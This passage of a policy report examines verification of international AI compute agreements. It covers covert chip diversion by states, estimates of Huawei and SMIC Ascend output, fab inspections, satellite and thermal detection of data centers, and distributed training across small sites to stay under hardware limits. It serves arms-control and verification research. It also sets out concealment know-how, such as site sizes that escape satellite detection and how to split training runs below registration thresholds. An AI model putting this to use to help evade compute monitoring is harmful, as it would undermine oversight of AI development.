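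In other respects, a state would be much harder to catch than a smuggler. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro group had to forge documents, whereas a government can issue real ones with false contents. It can order several companies to keep matching records, delay an inspector at the gate and imprison employees who talk. If the chips are already in its territory, it can move them from a declared data center to a secret one without crossing a border, so there would be no customs record to check.

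A state would also not need to sell the chips. Smugglers have to find customers, and much of what journalists know comes from dealers who advertised or agreed to talk. Epoch AI acknowledges that reporters are less likely to discover schemes a buyer organizes internally. Its 25 percent detection rate is for people who break the law for money and is based partly on an analogy with tax evaders, so there is little basis for applying it to a covert government project.

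The evidence also covers only American-designed chips that entered China against the wishes of the US government, which could draw on investigators, prosecutors and the manufacturer's sales records. China would need to know whether chips were being hidden in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. The smuggling cases provide almost no evidence about how well China could find out.

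## AI chips made in China by Huawei and SMIC

The records a verifier could get from Nvidia, TSMC and foreign customs services do not cover AI chips that China designs and makes at home, so outsiders have to infer how many there are. Published estimates of 2025 output by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips.

ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese designers have supplied about 904,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. That is roughly half of the computing power it counts in China. Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the total, and companies such as Alibaba and Cambricon supplied the rest.

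### From Huawei's designs to finished chips

Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, makes them using 7-nanometer-class processes. Export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and more error-prone. This affects large dies most, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect.

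The Ascend 910B has one large die and the 910C has two. The newer Ascend 950 also has two, but each is about 40 percent smaller than the earlier dies. In a September 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies so that SMIC could produce more working ones.

About a quarter of 910Cs failed during packaging in early 2025, according to industry sources cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies. Most of the HBM in these chips came from the South Korean company Samsung. Two Chinese firms, CXMT and the smaller XMC, are only beginning to make HBM in quantity.

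### Estimates of Ascend output

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has published the most detailed estimate. Its report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) combined shipment data with a model of how many dies and memory stacks Huawei could get. For its 2024 and 2025 figures, Epoch AI compared SemiAnalysis with the investment research firm Bernstein, the news outlets *Financial Times*, Bloomberg and 36Kr, and the US Commerce Department. For 2026, it modeled each source of memory separately.

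*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that China's output of AI chips would be 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. It bases this estimate on China's domestic capacity for dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and does not give a number of chips.

The table counts each 910B as about 0.34 H100e and each 910C as about 0.77, except in Epoch AI's totals, which are Epoch AI's own figures. To convert IFP's percentages, it uses rough proxies for American production of 10 million H100e in 2025 (about what companies sold worldwide) and 23 million in 2026 (Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia alone).

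| Year | Source | Ascend chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Financial Times* | 200,000 | 70,000 |
| 2024 | 36Kr | 400,000 | 140,000 |
| 2024 | Bernstein | 450,000 | 150,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 450,000 | 180,000 |
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 190,000 |
| 2025 | Commerce Department | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000, depending on the model |
| 2025 | IFP | No count | 100,000 to 400,000 (all Chinese chips) |
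| 2025 | Bloomberg | 300,000 (910C only) | 230,000 |
| 2025 | Bernstein | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, without foreign memory | 250,000 to 300,000 | 190,000 to 230,000 |
| 2026 | IFP | No count | 230,000 to 460,000 (all Chinese chips) |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, Huawei's plan | 600,000 (910C only) | 460,000 |
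| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

For 2025, the highest count of chips is four times the lowest, and the gap can be almost eightfold when measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). The counts differ partly because they don't all include the same chips. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have included only chips made entirely in China, whereas many Ascends contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. Patel and colleagues reject the figure of 200,000 because SMIC could make more than a million dies with a few percent of its advanced capacity.

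The two highest estimates for 2025 agree largely because Epoch AI took its 910C figure from SemiAnalysis, which it trusts more than the other sources. ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch AI. All the lower estimates in the table fall below Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for 2025, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, so the interval's accuracy depends on whether Epoch AI was right to trust SemiAnalysis over the other sources.

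Huawei's expected revenue is a weak check on the total for 2026. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips, according to *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware). If that came from 1.5 million chips, the average price would be $8,000, while Epoch AI assumes around $20,000 for the best model. The gap could mean that many of the chips are cheaper models, or that there are fewer than 1.5 million chips.

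### Yield and the dies from TSMC

SMIC's yield is one of the largest unknowns. Sources told CSIS in early 2025 that 20 percent of the Ascend dies on each wafer were fully functional, while the *Financial Times* reported 40 percent. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance. Huawei's customers have little interest in these dies, but a secret project might want them.

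If SMIC used 5,000 wafers a month for Ascend chips, with room for 80 dies on each, a yield of 20 percent and packaging losses of a quarter would give 360,000 910Cs a year, or about 280,000 H100e. A yield of 40 percent would double that. An outsider who knew the exact number of wafers but not the yield could therefore be wrong by 280,000 H100e. Outsiders also do not know how SMIC divides its wafers between Ascend chips and phone processors.

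Huawei also got a large supply of dies from TSMC by ordering through intermediaries, because US rules barred TSMC from supplying it. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers in 2024 through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei received more than 2 million dies, while Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. With two dies per 910C and the same packaging losses, the two estimates differ by about 340,000 chips, or 260,000 H100e.

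TSMC could count the dies it made but did not establish who would end up with them. The United States has since limited orders for such chips to approved designers. Even so, Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and server processors.

### Memory and unfinished chips

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many of these dies become finished chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks of HBM directly to China, including 7 million in the month after the United States announced controls in December 2024 but before it enforced them. Including stacks from other suppliers, China accumulated 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. An AI agreement that left a month between signing and the start of monitoring would encourage a similar rush to stockpile.

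Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate for the year depends on four sources of memory:

| Ascend model | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, including HBM saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

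The row for Chinese HBM is close to what Patel and colleagues forecast a year earlier for Huawei if it had no foreign memory, so the two sources differ less on Chinese HBM production than their totals suggest. Half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate use slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

The figures for smuggled memory are the least certain. SemiAnalysis accused two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, of sending high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China attached to non-functional chips. Both companies publish monthly revenue, so Epoch AI counted revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled memory and converted it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

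Dies can also sit in storage until memory arrives. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips from all sources. Hundreds of thousands of dies may therefore have been left over. If Huawei later found memory for them, its chip output would jump without SMIC making more dies, and inspectors who had started their count with new wafers would not know why.

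For some Chinese companies, public accounts reduce this uncertainty. Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, reported that it produced 127,673 units of all its products in 2025 and sold 117,436. Inspectors could ask where the remaining 10,000 or so went. Analysts have no comparable disclosure from Huawei.

### Connected factories with different legal status

Inspectors of Chinese chip factories would face a problem that export officials have already faced. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC buildings joined by an enclosed bridge, with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. For production they are effectively one factory, but US law treated them as two. One building made advanced chips and was on the Entity List, while the other could import many advanced machines because it officially made only older kinds of chip.

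The authors reject the claim that the buildings share nothing. They found similar arrangements elsewhere, including an unlisted company building a factory across the street from a listed company that works with Huawei. A buyer could also have machines delivered to a warehouse and move them into any factory later.

CSIS reported a move of this kind a few months later. Its sources said that two Chinese chip makers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American machines by promising to use them only for older chips. In early 2025, SMIC received many of these machines, along with some from a Huawei factory, for its main 7-nanometer plant in Shanghai. SMIC then aimed to raise the plant's output from about 20,000 wafers a month to 50,000 by the end of the year. The account relies on anonymous sources, but it fits the pattern SemiAnalysis had described.

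An inspector with access to only one of the connected buildings could not tell how many wafers the factory made, because a wafer could start in one building and finish in the other. An agreement would have to cover the whole complex, and inspectors would need a register of machines by serial number. They would also have to visit factories that officially make only older chips, because a machine missing from one could be the first sign of extra capacity elsewhere.

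### The Ascend 950, DeepSeek and Horinger

Huawei's current generation is the Ascend 950. The 950PR, which went into mass production in early 2026, processes the user's input. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for generating the answer. Each performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that demand for its AI chips exceeds supply, even as it moved the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company also postponed sales abroad. Chips that stay in China do not create the customs records in other countries that exports would have.

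It is unclear how much frontier training these chips can do. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimized V4 for Ascend. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips did some of the training, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages, and Huawei did not specify which stage used its hardware.

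DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 950DTs at a new data center in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If the report is right, this one site would take half as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Huawei's own data center at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation. Together, these equal 81,000 H100e (90 percent interval: 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

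They estimated Horinger's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Because the images cannot show which chips are inside, they inferred that from Epoch AI's sales estimates, assuming that chips start running four months after sale. Their chip count for Horinger is therefore not an independent check on Epoch's estimates. By their count, the site holds about 11 percent of the 910Cs sold by March 2026. They think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed it, so even if all three were full of 910Cs, roughly two-thirds of the chips would be elsewhere.

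The site also shows that Ascend chips would be harder to hide than newer American ones, because they need more power for the same computing capacity. Its computing equipment uses about 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. That is about twice Parshall's estimate for an H100 and its share of the server. The equipment in a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100e would need about 10 MW with Ascend chips, compared with about 5 MW with H100s.

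### What monitoring SMIC would require

Comparing wafers, memory and finished chips would be less reliable in China, where one government has authority over the whole supply chain and companies have stockpiled parts. Inspectors would need access to SMIC, to the memory and packaging firms, and to the factories Huawei is building for itself. Patel and colleagues cite reports that those factories could together produce more than SMIC by 2026.

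They would also need to know what is on each wafer, because the factory's total output would include both AI chips and phone processors. Even a small diversion would matter. At a 20 percent yield, a secret cluster of 5,000 H100e would take about 1,100 wafers, or about 2 percent of one month's output at SMIC's target of 50,000 wafers a month.

China might resist such access even if it were hiding no chips, because foreign inspectors would learn SMIC's yields and see which American machines it uses. CSIS considers SMIC's use of US equipment for 7-nanometer chips illegal under US law, so China could expect Washington to use the findings to tighten sanctions. An agreement would probably need rules on who sees the inspectors' data, or a promise that governments would not use it for export controls.

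If China refused, outsiders could look at what its factories buy from abroad:

- **Machine servicing.** Chinese factories still depend on foreign machines, parts and technicians. In 2024, Patel and colleagues thought that a complete American cutoff, including service, could leave existing plants severely handicapped or inoperable within six months. Service records could show which machines are running and whether someone has moved them. They would not show what the machines make, and they will cover less as Chinese toolmakers replace foreign suppliers.
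- **Chemicals and other supplies.** Purchases of these would give a rough total for wafers. If SMIC made 60,000 advanced wafers a month, the SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, an error of 5 percent would be 3,000 wafers. At a 20 percent yield, those could become about 170,000 H100e in a year. Purchases could therefore reveal a large undeclared factory but not a small diversion from a declared one.
- **Memory.** Foreign HBM has been the best outside measure, since Samsung's shipments gave analysts an upper limit on how many 910Cs Huawei could build. But the 950PR probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones and laptops, so a count of HBM would miss about 43 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Inspectors who recognized AI chips by their HBM could overlook it too.

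All three checks work only while China imports what it needs. After an agreement, it would also be hard to ensure that the checks are done honestly, because the foreign companies' home governments are parties with an interest in the result.

### How growing output changes the problem

Epoch AI expects Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to support about 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) a year by 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory industry, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030.

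Percentage errors that seem tolerable today would then cover far more chips. Epoch AI's interval for 2025 extends about 16 percent above and below its midpoint. Sixteen percent of 15 million H100e would be 2.4 million, more than three times what Huawei made in 2024 and 2025 together. Domestic memory would also replace the imports that outsiders can count. Inspections at Chinese factories would therefore become more necessary as production grew.

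### What China would have to take on trust

China faces the same problem with American chips, on a larger scale. It would have to rely on records from Nvidia, TSMC and the three big memory makers, all based in the United States or in places that depend on it for security. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e in 2026. If China could check that figure only to within 5 percent, more than a million H100e could be missing, more than Huawei's entire output for the year.

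The TSMC episode would give Chinese officials a reason for doubt. If Huawei could get millions of dies from TSMC through intermediaries against the US government's wishes, a secret American project with that government's help could presumably do the same. Trading access to SMIC for access to the factories that supply Nvidia would address both sides' concerns, but the US could not offer that trade alone, because most of those factories are in Taiwan and South Korea.

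## Finding data centers from satellite images

When chip records are missing or unreliable, inspectors can look for the data centers themselves. Commercial satellite images are sharp enough to show the equipment around a large data center, and researchers use them to estimate how many chips it holds. But these researchers nearly always know roughly where to look. Evidence that anyone could find a site without such a lead comes mainly from a single test.

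### What an image shows

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center catalog lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units stand around the building or on its roof and look like boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows of plain rectangles beside the building. A substation connects the site to the grid, and in the United States it usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a building, so only the cables show.

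Analysts need images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better to identify these features, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At that resolution, each pixel covers a square of ground 50 centimeters wide. The small fans on some cooling units appear clearly only at resolutions finer than 30 centimeters.

Satellite images do not show the chips inside a building. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may also have trouble distinguishing data centers from other industrial buildings. Analysts can sometimes learn about the interior before the roof goes on, because the foundations may show how many rows of servers the building will hold.

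Construction is easier to follow than operation because it changes a large area of ground. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images at ten-meter resolution, which is enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Sharper images show how far the work has progressed. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a building at a Chinese site that had all its chillers and lacked only its roof. Epoch AI compared it with earlier buildings there and inferred that it would be running by the end of 2026.

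### From a news report to a number of chips

Epoch AI's staff usually learn of data centers from text, such as company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases, and then use images to find the exact place. For example, they learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. After reading that some were in Madison County, they looked through images of the county and found a large area of cleared land. They recognized the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon data center in Indiana.

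The lead reduced the search from more than 3,000 American counties to one. Epoch AI sometimes finds data centers it was not looking for. While searching an Ohio business park for a Meta site, its staff came across Amazon and Microsoft sites, but they were already searching where they expected to find data centers.

Once they have located a site, they identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans. A statistical model, based on specifications for hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI then calculates the power available to the computing equipment (IT power) and the number of chips:

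IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of each chip × overhead for other computing equipment)

An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

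Few estimates will be this close. The model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, but Epoch AI had also used those figures to adjust the model. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI staff applied the cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts.

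The number of chips is less certain than the power, because Epoch AI often has to guess the chip model from what the owner has been buying. Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power and its chips use 1,000 watts each. With the overhead factor of 1.74 that Epoch AI uses for most chips not made by Nvidia, it would hold about 57,000 chips. If that estimate were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true number could be anywhere from 41,000 to 80,000. A state could therefore keep the 5,000 undeclared chips from the earlier example in a declared building of this size without the image contradicting its declaration.

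Epoch AI estimates that its catalog covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten had cited 15 percent earlier that year. The increase suggests that many of the missing data centers were easy to find once somebody looked. Most of the remaining ones are probably not secret either, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later.

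The method is worst at finding the sites that matter most to a verifier. Epoch AI concedes that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in news, rumors or databases, and that sites under 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. A government hiding a data center would try to prevent the announcements and reports that Epoch AI starts from.

### Construction in Ajman and turbines in Memphis

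Images are more reliable for checking an owner's claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on two large data centers.

One site was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, built by the company Khazna. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that construction had begun, and an image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images better.

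The first image in the Ajman series, from May 2024, shows two construction yards five months before the announcement. An analyst at the time would have had little reason to suspect a data center. Archived images are very useful once someone has chosen a suspected site to inspect, because they show when work began and what the builders installed.

The other case was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which had 200,000 GPUs. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations there, 8 MW and 150 MW. An image showed a third about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred that it would supply about the same amount, and the utility's plans confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

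Images also exposed a violation in Memphis. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although xAI's permits covered only 15. After complaints, the company began removing the extras, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The spring photographs were taken from an airplane flown over the site for this purpose, but the Federation of American Scientists argues that a satellite could have counted the turbines too. In either case, the people looking for a violation already knew where the site was.

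### Searching without a lead

According to the same study, satellite images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic, and automated detection is still mostly conceptual. However, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, had already tried it in 2025, when he published *Data Center Classifier*, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images.

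Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognized every data center in its sample with a capacity above 10 MW and none below. The four sites it missed had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

Four small sites are too few to establish a detection rate. Even a program that finds 53 percent of such sites would miss all four about 5 percent of the time. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites. At 95 percent confidence, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 percent if there were ten large sites, or 90 percent if there were 30.

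The sample also has a gap between 3.2 MW, the capacity of the largest site the program missed, and 10 MW, so the results do not show how well the program detects sites in that range. This range includes the 6 MW sites, with 5,000 H100s each, across which a state might split a prohibited training run. As far as Koopmanschap and Barten's account shows, none of the sites in the sample were hidden, so the results also do not show whether the program can find deliberately concealed sites.

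A search of a whole country also depends on the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the program mistakes for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report this rate for Clymer's program, so the rates in the following table are illustrative. The table is for a hypothetical country with a million buildings large enough to consider, five of which are secret data centers, and a program that flags all five.

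| False-positive rate | Ordinary buildings flagged | Buildings flagged for each secret site |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | About 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 200 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 21 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 3 |

A program that wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary buildings would thus produce 2,000 false alarms for every secret site. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01 percent, researchers would have to run the program on about 30,000 ordinary buildings and get no false alarms.

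A false alarm takes little time to check if a person can dismiss it by looking at the image. At ten minutes each, one analyst could review 10,000 buildings in about 1,700 hours, less than a working year. Buildings that still look suspicious afterwards take more work, because inspectors would need other evidence or a visit. Baker and colleagues therefore expect satellite images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

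Many of the buildings left after this review would be real data centers without AI chips, and inspectors could rule out these sites only by visiting them or asking their owners for records.

### How detection becomes harder at smaller sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten examined what a data center of each size looks like from outside. They focused on cooling, which they consider the main feature that distinguishes data centers from other buildings.

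A site with 100,000 H100e uses about 100 MW. The equipment at such a site is not analyzed separately, but Epoch AI's catalog contains sites of about this size, such as Huawei's at Horinger.

A site with 10,000 H100e uses about 10 MW and typically has rows of cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers. This equipment is seldom worth the cost below 5 to 10 MW. The computing hardware fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside such a small building would be unusual.

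A site with 1,000 H100e needs about 1 MW and can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have the same equipment. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and nothing on the outside identifies it as a data center.

| Size | Power | Typical cooling | US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
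|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of those up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43% |

The argument for a sharp drop between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e depends on the amount of equipment. A 10 MW site needs far more cooling than an ordinary building of its size, while a 1 MW site needs about as much as a hospital might have. The percentages alone do not show this drop, since both kinds of equipment appear on about 3 percent of buildings. In a country with a million buildings, either kind would produce some 30,000 candidates.

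Even above 10 MW, the argument has exceptions. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips produce more heat in the same space. For now, a program trained to look for cooling equipment could miss some large sites that nobody has tried to hide.

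The limit is also measured in power, so the amount of computing it corresponds to varies with the chips. With Huawei's chips, as at Horinger, 10 MW would support only about 4,800 H100e. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, the newer xAI site, imply about 11,800 for the same power. As chips become more efficient, a 10 MW site will hold more computing capacity and look much the same from above.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare these sizes with the number of existing data centers, using figures from *Compute at Scale* (2023) by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The paper estimated with 70 percent confidence that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW. For sites above 0.1 MW, the estimate was 10,000 to 30,000. The number above 1 MW must lie between these two estimates. Inspectors could probably visit every site above 10 MW over a few years, but visiting 30,000 sites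 would be much harder.

Pilz and Heim probably undercounted, because their data lacked many sites in China and many that companies run for themselves. The number has also grown. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab alone had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, most of them for AI. A secret data center might be harder to spot in such a city, among many similar buildings, than in a remote place where any large new building would attract attention.

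### Heat and aerial photographs

Ordinary images show that a site has cooling equipment, while thermal images can show whether the equipment is running. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises these images to investors as a way to learn when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before its owner announces it.

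SatVu's main example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where an image shows heat from the coolers, transformers and electrical yards. The company says the image shows which parts of the site are active, which seems plausible. But Rockdale is a well-known site and one of the largest of its kind in the United States, and the company gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for unknown sites. SatVu also says its monitoring works regardless of weather, although thick cloud blocks thermal radiation as well as visible light.

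Thermal images could help assess buildings that a first search has flagged. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run constantly. An office with similar coolers would give off less heat at night. Checking for this pattern takes several images a day, and a steady temperature would not rule out a cold store or a factory that runs around the clock.

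Until recently, few satellites could take such images. SatVu's first, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023 (European Space Agency, *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*). HotSat-2 followed in March 2026, and its first published images showed energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. A third satellite has since begun sending images (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026). SatVu says a future constellation could photograph a place up to 20 times a day (Lagonsin, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, 2026).

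Each SatVu thermal image covers 16 square kilometers, so photographing all of China once would take about 600,000 of them. Inspectors could skip empty land, but they would still do better to check a list of suspected sites than to search a whole country. Resolution also limits what they could find. The roof of a 2,000-square-meter building would fill about 160 pixels, while a 12-meter container would fill two or three.

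Drones and airplanes can photograph sites at centimeter resolution, from the side as well as from above. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect aerial surveillance to miss data centers of about the same sizes as satellites do, because it also shows only the outside of a building. A state can also close its airspace, so flights are hardest to arrange over the countries that inspectors most need to check.

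### Deliberate concealment

Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most data centers of at least 10,000 H100e only if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, they think nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of that size or even of 100,000 H100e, though the larger ones would be hard to hide.

Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from planning to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a state building a new one in secret would have to keep it unnoticed while satellites passed over the construction many times. The state could avoid most of that exposure by moving chips into an existing building. It could also build underground, where the evidence would be mainly excavation and cooling. Electricity data could provide a separate check on a building that looked ordinary from above.

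Intelligence agencies may do better than Clymer's program because they can take more images, combine them with other information and assign more analysts.

Sharper images alone probably wouldn't help the agencies much with the smallest sites. A container with 100 H100e has no distinctive features on the outside, and even in a sharper image its air conditioner would look like any other. The agencies would probably benefit more from leads that researchers who rely on public information can't get. If a source named the town where a secret site was being built, analysts could examine every large building there, much as Epoch AI's staff did in Madison County.

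## Finding small computing sites through electricity data

Satellite images are unlikely to reveal a data center much smaller than 10 MW, so a state or company might divide its hidden chips among many small sites. Dividing them helps only if the sites can train one model together. Recent methods allow this, though they waste much of the hardware's computing power. Each site would still need electricity around the clock, and utilities measure how much their customers use.

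### Training one model at many sites

Ordinary training needs very fast links between chips because they combine their results at every step. Distributed training avoids most of this traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model between exchanges. In a family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site sends only the total change in its copy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The sites average their changes, apply the average and resume training from the same weights. They can also compress the changes before sending them. For a model with 160 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, sending one update at 100 megabits per second would take about seven hours. Compressing the update 150-fold would reduce that to about three minutes.

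*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates how large a model somebody could train across small sites without registering any hardware. In the simulation, every site stays within the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100e and has a 100-megabit connection, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data center.

The run can last up to 740 days. The limit is based on the idea that a later run with better chips and methods would overtake a very long one. At today's rate of progress, the longest sensible run is about four and a half months. Rahman expects much slower progress under a strict agreement, which would make longer runs worthwhile.

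The simulator subtracts several losses from the sites' raw computing power. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which wastes 2 to 10 percent of the computing. Averaging the work of many sites usually causes the largest loss, and in some runs it leaves only 15 percent of the computing useful. Small sites also have little memory, so the state has to train a smaller model for longer than would be efficient. The last column of the table shows the size of an efficient run in one data center that would produce an equally good model.

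| Size of run | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (MIRI draft limit) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

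Splitting a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP across 34 sites costs about three times as much as doing it in a single data center. Faster connections of 1 gigabit per second reduce the number of sites to 16 and lower the cost considerably, to $13 million. Rahman points out that a fast connection is cheap compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars of hardware at each site, so an agreement could not count on connections being slow.

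The result for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could be far off in either direction, because Rahman took the main efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to as many as 250 times that number. The result for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is fairly secure. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about half the MIRI limit, and did better than the simulator had predicted in some respects.

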